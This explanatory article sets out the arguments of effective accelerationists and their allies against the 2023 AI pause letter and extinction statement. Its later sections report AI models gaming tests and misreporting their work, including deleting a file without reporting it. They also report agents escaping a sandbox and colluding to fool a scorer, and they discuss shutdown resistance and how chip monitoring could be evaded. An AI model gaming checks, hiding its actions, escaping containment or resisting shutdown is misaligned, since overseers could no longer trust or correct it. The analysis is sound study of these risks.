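# Effective accelerationism's opposition to the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

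## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the movement that opposed them

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its members want people to develop technology, above all artificial intelligence, as fast as possible. In the spring of 2023, two non-profits published texts that took a much more fearful view of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the pause letter. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, which was a single sentence. Members of e/acc and their allies rejected both texts, as did many critics who had no connection with e/acc.

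### What the two texts asked for

The pause letter, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all key developers. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared, independently audited safety protocols to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

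The signatories also wanted measures that would last well beyond six months: new regulators for AI, official tracking of large stocks of compute (the chips and processing time used to train and run models), watermarks on synthetic content, a certification system, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. They specified that their proposal was "not a pause on AI development in general". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, dated 31 March 2023, explained that research could continue, that products already on the market could stay there, and that the request applied only to "a very small pool of actors". It conceded that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4" and that the wider governance measures would take longer than six months. It suggested measuring a model's power by the amount of computation in its training run, but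 named no threshold.

The signatories were concerned about more than extinction. They asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, take over fulfilling jobs, or one day outnumber and replace people, and they objected that "unelected tech leaders" were making such decisions for everyone. OpenAI had written that at some point the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit the growth of compute, and the signatories answered that "that point is now."

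By 5 May 2023 the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures on the pause letter. Prominent signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Emad Mostaque of the AI company Stability AI, a few research scientists at DeepMind, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. On 31 March the Institute claimed that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed, though it admitted that someone had maliciously added false names before the launch. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic are not on its published list of the most prominent signatories.

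All three of those company heads signed the extinction statement of 30 May 2023, which reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with executives from Microsoft and Google, and notes that no leader of Meta had signed. Bengio signed this one as well, as did Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not sign. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a report by the German broadcaster DW, points out that the signatories did not describe the danger, propose a remedy or say who should act. The organisers had kept the statement short to make it easier for experts to voice their worry and to see how many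 others shared it.

So the letter called for an action, while the statement only ranked a risk. Someone who thinks nobody could enforce a pause has reason to object to the letter but not to the statement. Someone who thinks AI cannot cause extinction has reason to object to the whole statement but only part of the letter, which also warned of propaganda and lost jobs. A chief executive could sign the statement in May, ranking AI alongside nuclear war, and go on training larger models in June without contradicting it. Calling something a global priority does imply that somebody should act, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of guardrails and new institutions in the press release, but the signatories did not commit themselves to any of this.

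### A joke at effective altruism's expense

When the letter appeared, e/acc was less than a year old. Nadia Asparouhova writes in *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, that a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced "effective accelerationism" in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". The name was a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Part of the movement works on extinction risk from AI.

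The founders described the movement's origins in a live audio conversation on Twitter in early March 2023, a few weeks before the letter. According to an unofficial transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Jezos met his co-founder, who goes by bayeslord, in similar audio rooms, where five or ten people, perhaps twenty, talked at three or four in the morning. They bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety". Jezos recalled that EA was popular "and we decided to troll them a bit"; he thought another user, Zesty, had come up with the name. According to bayeslord, they put a "joke label" on beliefs that many people in technology already held, and the label spread partly because the founders had written little down, which left critics less to attack.

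The joke had serious motives behind it. Jezos described talented friends who had read so much about AI doom that they despaired of the future, and engineers worn down by bureaucracy at large companies. He wanted a culture that would make such people build things. A 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on technologies that could wreck civilisation had alarmed bayeslord. In bayeslord's admittedly loose paraphrase, Bostrom's remedy was world government and a global panopticon, and bayeslord feared that rich effective altruists might get something like it.

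The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took part in the same conversation and called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist", but said he was not sure he was fully an effective accelerationist. The founders were already using "decel", a derogatory short form of "decelerationist", for anyone who wanted to slow technology down, and worrying about licences for training and controls on chips. Their case against a pause therefore existed before the Institute asked for one. In a Twitter conversation that March, the musician Grimes told the founders that they were "freaking people out" and driving non-profits to press for regulation, according to The New Atlantis. She signed the extinction statement in May.

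### The argument against central control

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) had published the reasoning behind the joke on 10 July 2022, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of bullet points they described as "quickly put together". The list starts from physics. Jeremy England, a physicist, has proposed that matter under a steady flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of that energy. Jezos and bayeslord take this to mean that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more usable energy. In their account, life is matter that captures energy by copying itself, which leads to evolution. Intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation, because a creature that recognises patterns can find resources within its own lifetime.

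The two founders then apply the idea to society. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms", made up of many people, that compete for resources. A market moves resources towards those that prove useful, so the founders describe capitalism itself as a form of intelligence. In their account, it adapts as a species does, by producing many variants and keeping those that work.

The founders argue that a central authority cannot do this job. Controllers rely on "low-order models", which follow an intervention's direct effect and perhaps the effect of that effect, but no further. Information decays as it moves up a hierarchy, and if the people at the top are corrupt, everything beneath them goes wrong. Even a state that could watch everything would have to reduce what it saw to models that humans can read, and the founders think no such model can capture a chaotic system. Controllers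 therefore make their task easier by reducing variance, which in e/acc writing means the diversity of approaches that people are trying at once. But selection needs variance, so the controlled system adapts more slowly and in the long run loses to a freer one. The founders conclude that the best response to a new technology is "letting the free market find how to extract utility" from it. The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* contrast this course with the "anti-AGI factions" of EA (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly everything).

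The mathematical support for the claim about variance is the fundamental theorem of natural selection, by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher. The two founders state it as follows: average fitness in a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. A simple case shows why. Let type $i$ make up a share $p_i$ of a population and leave $w_i$ copies of itself in each generation. Average fitness is $\bar{w} = \sum_i p_i w_i$. One generation later the share of type $i$ is $p_i w_i / \bar{w}$, because the types that copy themselves more have gained ground, and the average has risen by

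$$\Delta \bar{w} = \frac{\sum_i p_i w_i^2 - \bar{w}^2}{\bar{w}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}}.$$

If half the population leaves 0.9 copies each and the other half leaves 1.1, the average number of copies rises from 1 to 1.01 in one generation. With 0.5 and 1.5, it rises to 1.25. In March 2023 Jezos drew the political lesson, saying that "if you want to go fast you have to embrace variance" and that decels want to kill variance because uniform things are easier to control.

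The algebra is correct, but it supports less than the founders claim. Fitness here means only the rate of copying, so a firm that grows by selling something harmful counts as fit. The formula also treats each type's fitness as fixed, whereas a powerful new technology changes conditions for everyone. In the second example, the average rises because the weaker half shrinks and the stronger half replaces it, which works only if a failed variant does not destroy the others. Jezos granted that more variance brings "more potential for downside" but trusted the upside to outweigh it. That is often a good bet among separate firms, but the signatories of the extinction statement were worried about a failure that would leave nobody to select from.

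His own example from the March conversation has the same feature. He said China set one Covid policy for the whole country, while American states tried different ones and so found the best trade-off faster. He offered no figures, and which trade-off is best depends on how one weighs deaths against growth. Even if he is right, states can learn from each other because one state's bad policy does most of its damage within that state, and other states can see the results.

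The general case against planners is old and respectable, and economists will associate it with Friedrich Hayek. It is strongest against anyone who claims to know the optimal path for a civilisation, and weaker against the pause letter. Halting a handful of training runs requires much less knowledge, only a way to measure the runs and good reason to think them dangerous. The letter's signatories cited human cloning and changes to the human germline as work that societies had already stopped, which they had done without a full theory of society. In March 2023 bayeslord partly conceded the point about scale, saying that controlling a complex system until tomorrow or next week might be all right, but that controlling one over thousands or millions of years was "laughable". The letter's proposed pause of six months is much closer to the shorter timescale.

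It is also unclear whether the pause itself would have reduced variance, since it would have stopped a few of the largest runs and left every smaller model alone. Jezos had just argued that many specialised models would beat a few central ones, and that millions of teams would search better than "200 researchers in SF". By that reasoning, halting only the largest runs might even have increased variance. His argument applies much more strongly to the rest of the letter, which called for shared protocols, a certification system and new regulatory authorities. These would have imposed uniform rules from above and would not have expired after six months.

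### From what nature favours to what people should do

Besides this practical argument, the founders draw a moral conclusion. They write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by embracing the tendency towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy. They say they have no particular loyalty to biological life, and Jezos's wing expects intelligence to move to other materials to reach the stars.

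The standard objection, which goes back to David Hume, is that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be unless a value is added from somewhere else. The philosopher Émile Torres raised it against Verdon's writings in *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (Truthdig, December 2023), calling the step from facts to values a fallacy that any philosophy undergraduate would spot. Torres also doubted the physics, because England's theory is speculative and England does not extend it to economics. A reader of the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made the moral point with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil; the doctor may be right about the chemistry, but that gives him no reason to let her die.

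Mother Jones reports that fans of e/acc consider faster innovation both a moral good and inevitable, which raises a second difficulty. If physics guarantees the outcome, no movement is needed to bring it about and an open letter can't prevent it. If people can stop it, then "the universe favours it" describes only a tendency, and people may ask whether to go along with it. Regulators are also products of evolution, and e/acc's founders count hierarchies of control as part of a civilisation's intelligence.

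Jezos later explained in *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* that he was founding a company that used thermodynamics for engineering and wanted to connect the two lines of thought. The political case doesn't need thermodynamics. Andreessen's version in March 2023 rested on human welfare. He argued that growth had stagnated since the 1970s, that people needed "more material progress", and that every delay deprived them of something. When he asked whether that was e/acc, Jezos replied, "Nailed it." This version avoids Hume's objection because it starts from a value that nearly everyone shares, including the letter's signatories. But it turns the dispute over a pause into a comparison between the welfare lost to a delay and the danger averted by it, and the two founders had not quantified either.

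## The argument that a pause could not be enforced and would help China

A pause averts danger only if the developers who matter stop, and critics of the letter doubted that they would. Some thought nobody could hold AI back because software is so easy to copy. Others thought a government could, but only by watching everyone and using force. Andreessen (2023) made both arguments in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June. He wrote that AI was "like air", with free courses and open source programs multiplying by the day, and that stopping it would take a world government that controlled every computer and seized "rogue GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips that train most AI models). He was answering people who would ban AI to keep it from criminals, which is far more than the letter's signatories had asked for.

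### Leaked weights and fragile chips

The idea that AI had already escaped control predates the letter. When the e/acc founders held their Twitter conversation in early March 2023, someone had just posted the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA on a public file-sharing network. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run and alter it. The unofficial transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, lists one speaker as Amjad, who spoke of the coding company Replit's AI as his own product. He was delighted by the leak. "It's impossible to lock this down," he said, and he predicted more leaks and "renegade weights". Jezos agreed that anyone trying to control open models would eventually have to give up, because the models would keep mutating.

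Later in the same conversation, Amjad asked about plans to regulate GPUs, and the founders sounded much less sure. In reply, bayeslord said that people had suggested this, along with licences for training models. He called it a "massive risk" and chipmaking "the most fragile point in the whole stack". Jezos worried about China's hold on metals, an invasion of Taiwan before the United States had built enough chip factories, and a future in which Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold only to approved organisations. He wanted to build AI on completely different hardware that would not rely on the existing supply chain, which suggests that he thought such controls were possible.

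Amjad and bayeslord can both be right, because they were talking about different things. Amjad meant a trained model, which fits in a file. The licences that worried bayeslord would apply to training the next one, which at the frontier takes thousands of chips running together for weeks or months. Shavit (2023) made the same distinction in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, in the same month as the letter. He conceded that people can copy the weights of a forbidden model undetectably once it is trained, and run them on consumer GPUs. He thought it would be ethically unacceptable to police people's own computers to prevent this, but he argued that inspectors could catch the large training run itself.

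His design has three parts. The chip's built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, so that an inspector can check whether the recorded run would have produced those snapshots. Governments track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody can stockpile them secretly. Inspectors need to examine only a random sample, because a large run leaves traces on so many chips. If one chip in twenty took part in a forbidden run, an inspector who checked 100 at random would have a $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent, chance of missing them all. Shavit presented this as a list of problems to solve, not a finished system. Buyers already owned hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and the scheme works only as long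 as the most dangerous models need very large runs.

The LLaMA leak is therefore weak evidence against the pause. The signatories did not ask anyone to withdraw a released model, and copying LLaMA does not give the copier the compute to train something more powerful than GPT-4. The leak is stronger evidence against rules on who may use a model after its release. The Future of Life Institute seems to have understood this, since its April 2023 policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause*, included measures to prevent and track leaks. The brief also recommended that governments give developers large amounts of AI compute only after a risk assessment, and that chips alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. These proposals were close to the list of approved buyers that Jezos had worried about six weeks earlier.

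### Surveillance and force

The fear of surveillance came from "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the 2019 paper by Bostrom that had alarmed bayeslord. Bayeslord said that its remedy also included predictive policing, and that the pandemic had made such a system seem more realistic to him. One of Bostrom's examples was an imagined weapon of mass destruction that anyone could make at home from cheap materials. If destruction were that easy, a government might have to watch everybody. But in 2023 only a handful of companies could train a model beyond GPT-4, and monitoring them would have been more like inspecting reactors than reading everyone's messages.

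Later that month, Eliezer Yudkowsky published an article in TIME that seemed to prove bayeslord right. Yudkowsky, who has warned for some twenty years that superhuman AI would kill everyone, refrained from signing the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and set a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

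Opponents of the pause soon used the article against the letter. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank with no tie to e/acc, brought up the airstrikes in the second sentence of its 6 April 2023 blog post, *Stop the AI Pause*. Andreessen's June essay also listed airstrikes on data centres among the demands of people who fear AI. In annotations on the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs objected that Yudkowsky was "scarcely a typical critic of AI".

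Yudkowsky answered his critics on 30 and 31 March. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, and that he had been frank about this so that honest opponents could argue that his treaty wasn't worth it. He denied proposing a nuclear first strike and said he meant that states should bomb the data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He agreed that threatening a country that had never signed the treaty would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

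Both bayeslord and Yudkowsky thought a permanent worldwide ban would need states with enormous powers of enforcement, but they disagreed about whether extinction was likely enough to justify those powers. But a government can enforce a six-month halt at a few companies, most of them American, with the licences, fines and court orders it uses on any other industry. The signatories asked for "at least" six months, however, and a longer halt depends more on countries that never agreed to it.

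### What inspectors could find

Researchers have since worked out in more detail what monitoring could achieve. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that compute is a better point of control than data or algorithms, partly because inspectors can detect it and suppliers can withhold it. The supply chain is as narrow as bayeslord feared. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print them, and three firms produce the special memory they need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes monitoring chips in use by measuring the power, heat and network traffic of data centres, and points out that nuclear inspectors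 already use round-the-clock surveillance.

Hidden chips are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually detect. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. One classifier of satellite images detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. If the owner is trying to conceal the site, inspectors cannot rule out hidden facilities of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. On the order of a million chips have no known owner.

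Whether that ruins an agreement depends on where governments set the limit. An H100 performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, so if training uses 40 percent of that, 10,000 chips perform $4 \times 10^{18}$. Such a site would take 29 days to reach $10^{25}$ operations, which is near outside estimates for GPT-4, and almost eight years to reach $10^{27}$. Today a violator could therefore secretly repeat a training run the size of 2023's frontier runs, but would struggle to hide one a hundred times larger.

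Cheating on a pause gets easier as better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also warns that developers may learn to combine many small clusters into one large training run. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, acknowledged the problem in a 2023 interview, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). He said that inspectors could detect large GPU farms from space, but he compared smaller and more efficient models to nuclear bombs that fit in a suitcase. The critics' argument on this point has become stronger since 2023. Monitoring can probably delay development at the frontier, but it gets harder every year that an agreement prohibits the same capability.

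### The race with China

Even if Washington could police its own companies, it could not order Chinese ones to stop. In their March conversation the e/acc founders mentioned China as a threat to the supply of chips, as an example of bad Covid policy and, in passing, as a country with which a conflict was brewing, but not as a reason to reject a pause. No e/acc statement from that spring argues that a pause would help China, although other people were raising the question, because the Institute answered it in its FAQs on 31 March. Among the movement's allies, the first documented version is the last part of Andreessen's essay of 6 June 2023. It runs roughly as follows:

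1. China's Communist Party is developing AI too, and sees it as a means of controlling people.
2. The Party intends to spread its system abroad through telephone networks, loans and consumer apps.
3. The greatest risk of AI is therefore that China achieves global dominance and the West does not.
4. The West should drive AI forward as fast and as hard as it can. In his words, "We win, they lose."

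The fourth point follows from the third only if a slower West would not slow China down and racing is no more dangerous than losing. Andreessen addressed the danger earlier in the essay by denying that AI could ever decide to kill anyone, a claim that the next section examines.

A simple model shows how much depends on that denial. Suppose a country that races alone gains $v$ and its rival loses $v$. Suppose also that each country that races inflicts an expected harm $c$ on both countries, for instance through an accident that crosses borders. If both race, the gains and losses cancel out and each country suffers an expected harm of $2c$. In each cell, the American result comes first.

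| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | $0,\ 0$ | $-v-c,\ \ v-c$ |
| **US races** | $v-c,\ \ -v-c$ | $-2c,\ -2c$ |

Whatever China does, racing changes the American result by $v - c$. If $v$ is larger than $c$, the United States does best by racing in either case, and so does China. With $v = 3$ and $c = 1$, each country does 2 better by racing than by pausing, but if both race, both finish at −2 instead of the 0 they would get if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would gain by cheating on a joint pause, so a promise isn't enough. They need a way to detect a violation in time to respond.

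If racing does no harm, or does good on balance, as Andreessen believed, even a perfectly verified pause is pointless. If $c$ is larger than $v$, a country should stop even when its rival does not. The Future of Life Institute took this position in its FAQs, writing that nobody "wins" by building systems that may prove uncontrollable. The China argument works only if the danger is smaller than the prize, so it can't refute someone who thinks AI may cause extinction. It is strongest against anyone who sees a moderate risk and has no way to check what China does. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement.

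Tegmark told Albergotti that the China problem was "overhyped" and that lobbyists used it to derail regulation. Andreessen said that mentioning China changed his conversations with policymakers in Washington, as Mollman (2023) reported that July in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*. Tegmark also argued that the Communist Party had restrained its technology companies more than Washington had, and would not want one of them to build something that could overthrow it. That may be true, but a government that wants to control its own companies may not want foreign inspectors in its data centres.

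### How much of the lead a pause would cost

The Institute's other reply was that six months is "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". It offered no estimate of the gap, but one can check the claim with a simple sum. Let $L$ be the American lead in months, $P$ the length of a pause that only American companies observe, and $r$ the rival's speed during the pause as a fraction of its normal speed. The lead that remains is

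$$L - rP.$$

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps between four and 14 months. A six-month pause would be one month shorter than that average. The comparison includes OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, however, describes the gap as "effectively closed" and finds that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today (2026).

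| American lead before the pause | Lead afterwards, rival at full speed ($r = 1$) | Lead afterwards, rival at half speed ($r = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months (Epoch AI, largest gap) | 8 months | 11 months |
| 7 months (Epoch AI, average) | 1 month | 4 months |
| 4 months (Epoch AI, smallest gap) | −2 months | 1 month |
| None (Stanford's AI Index) | −6 months | −3 months |

With the average gap, the Institute is right, but a rival working at full speed would be only a month behind when the pause ended. With the smallest gap, that rival would overtake. The calculation probably overstates somewhat how much of their lead American companies would lose, because the letter allowed them to continue research and work on smaller models, and they could have resumed at a faster pace than before the pause. It also gives no value to any safety gained during the pause.

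Much therefore depends on $r$, and the United States may be able to influence it in two ways, one of which is to restrict China's access to chips. In October 2022 the American government introduced export controls that denied China high-performance chips, as Shavit noted. Some Chinese companies got round the controls by renting computing power from cloud providers, according to the Future of Life Institute's April brief. If a shortage of chips doubled the time that Chinese developers needed for each advance, $r$ would be 0.5. But the export controls would have caused that slowdown, not an American pause, and a government can restrict chips whether or not its own companies stop training.

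The other is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If Chinese developers relied heavily on it, an American pause would eventually slow them too. They could keep learning from the American models already on the market, but their progress would slow as the gap closed and they ran out of stronger models to learn from. A tie would therefore be more likely than a large Chinese lead.

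Distillation also weakens the case for racing. If Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, faster American releases help them improve their own. Andreessen's essay already had this problem, because if AI is "like air" and spreads everywhere, it is hard to see how one country could keep a decisive lead.

### What the signatories expected

Many people who signed the letter agreed with its critics that no pause would happen. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed signatories for *Why They're Worried*, a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, received 37 contributions and held 21 interviews. Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and several thought it unrealistic or even the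 wrong step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Most had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. About a quarter of those approached responded, so the result may not hold for the tens of thousands who signed later, but Tegmark likewise told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing one.

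The respondents also saw the same problem between companies that Andreessen saw between countries. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. The Institute had hoped that a public commitment by all of them would ease the pressure to keep going, and one signatory, Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia, believed the letter gave cautious companies "some cover".

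No laboratory paused in 2023, and a year later the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the pause had not happened. The prediction that a pause would help China was therefore never tested, nor was the Institute's assurance that six months would be too short for China to benefit.

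## The argument that extinction warnings are mistaken and serve large AI companies

Arguments about enforcement and China did not apply to the extinction statement, so its opponents had to argue that the danger was imaginary or that the people warning of it had something to gain. Andreessen argued both in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published a week after the statement. He did not mention the statement by name, but linked to news reports about the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, and to Yudkowsky's article in TIME. He had politicians in mind, and told the technology writer Ben Thompson that a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

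Neither Jezos nor bayeslord is known to have commented on the extinction statement in May or June 2023, though both were active on Twitter and may have done so. Andreessen's essay is the fullest reply from anyone close to e/acc, but he did not mention the movement in it, and the e/acc founders' theory conflicts with his on an important point.

### Whether code can have goals

Andreessen argued that an AI is a program like any other, which takes an input, processes it and produces an output, and that people own and control it. Animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution favoured those that did. AI has no such history, so he saw no reason it would have a motive to kill, and he called expecting one "a profound category error". AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", he wrote, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He thought the fear came from an old myth, retold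 from Prometheus to *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*.

The usual reply is that "wanting" can mean a feeling, which a program may well lack, or a pattern of behaviour, in which a system picks whatever action brings a certain result closer and tries another if someone blocks the first. A chess program has no feelings about winning, but it still chooses moves that help it win. Whether an AI is dangerous therefore depends on what result it steers towards and how good it is at getting there, not on whether it is alive.

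Developers build this kind of steering into their models. During training, software scores a model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developer actually wants. Suppose a model can solve a task honestly with probability $p$, or fake a solution that passes the automatic check with probability $q$. Suppose also that the developer catches a share $d$ of the successful fakes and gives them no credit. Faking then scores higher on average whenever

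$$q(1-d) > p.$$

On a hard task with $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.9$, honesty scores higher only if the developer catches more than 78 percent of the fakes. Otherwise, training will tend to strengthen the faking, even though nobody asked for it and whether or not the model feels anything.

People who expect a catastrophe also argue that a capable enough system might resist being switched off, whatever its aim, because almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and has more money and computing power. This further step is less secure because it assumes that the system will pursue one aim over long periods and in unfamiliar situations. Faking a test result does not show that a model will do this.

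Andreessen's appeal to evolution fits badly with e/acc's own theory. The founders applied selection to companies as well as animals, and Jezos expected open models to keep mutating. If developers copy and alter the successful models and drop the rest, those models are under selection. The founders also looked forward to intelligence moving beyond biology, so they are unlikely to have shared Andreessen's view that AI is comparable to a toaster.

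Alan Jacobs, in his annotations on Andreessen's essay, pointed out that it begins by promising every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor and a few pages later calls AI mere code. Jacobs saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but thought Andreessen had answered the question with name-calling. In Andreessen's defence, a machine can act patiently without feeling patient, but by the same reasoning it can act destructively without malice.

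The extinction statement could be true even if AI never decides anything, since a person could use it to design a pathogen. Andreessen agreed that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He proposed enforcing existing laws, which already make it a crime to produce a bioweapon, and using AI for defence, because defenders would have the same capabilities as attackers. But prosecution comes too late to stop a pandemic, and defenders with equal capabilities could still fail, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

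### What tests of AI models have found

Andreessen also called the fear unscientific. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know a danger zone was near. These were fair questions, since nobody can run an experiment on extinction, but both the warning and his denial rest on smaller claims that researchers can test. For example, if people control AI as they control a toaster, models should rarely break their users' rules to get a result.

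In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of this, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Researchers had models hack into simulated computer systems to find a hidden string of characters, within a fixed scope and set of rules. Another AI model then read the record of each run and marked any step it judged out of bounds. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, without being prompted to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 9.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The true rates may be higher, because the monitoring model can miss cases.

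AISI had accidentally made one task impossible to solve. The model working on it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI does not conclude that the models meant to deceive anyone, and some may have misunderstood the rules.

The security company Gray Swan tested models on more ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

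| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

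Models have also broken rules in ways that had consequences outside the test. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

All this counts heavily against the idea that AI does only what people tell it to do, but it does not establish that AI will cause extinction. The agents were trying to complete, or appear to complete, jobs that people had given them, and a model that cheats on a test is a long way from one that could defeat every human effort to stop it. Optimists can also take some comfort from AISI's finding of no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more. The spread in cheating rates, from 0.8 to 62.8 percent, suggests that developers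 can do a lot to reduce cheating in training. AISI warns, however, that even at a constant rate, cheating by more capable models could do more damage and be harder to detect. Andreessen's question about the danger zone remains open because no particular rate of cheating shows where it begins.

### Jobs and propaganda

Andreessen also dismissed the pause letter's warnings about jobs and propaganda. On jobs, he argued that people wrongly assume there is a fixed amount of work to divide between humans and machines. In his account, technology makes goods cheaper, buyers spend what they save on other things, and new industries hire the people who lost their jobs. He also argued that wages rise because workers with better tools produce more. He said that after two decades of panic about outsourcing and automation, the world in late 2019 had more jobs at higher wages than ever.

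This is a good argument about machines that do only some of the work. If AI can do the new jobs as well as people can, and for less money, employers have no reason to hire people for them. Andreessen considered this case and predicted that prices would fall almost to zero and consumers' spending power would soar. But spending power also depends on income, and people without wages would need another source of it. In response to fears about inequality, he argued that companies get rich by selling to everyone, as Tesla did by moving from sports cars to cheaper models. That explains why products become widely available, but not how people without an income would pay for them.

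On propaganda, he said that once anyone sets up a system to restrict terrible content, governments and activists will inevitably use it to censor much more. Yet his own remedy for fake videos was to let people verify real content with cryptographic signatures, which is similar to the watermarks that the letter's signatories wanted.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen conceded that it isn't enough to attack people's motives, but he spent much of the essay doing so. He borrowed a model that the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983, using the example of a law against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaign openly for the law because they think drinking is wrong, while bootleggers quietly favour it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The two groups don't need to meet, and a politician can please both while citing only the Baptists' arguments.

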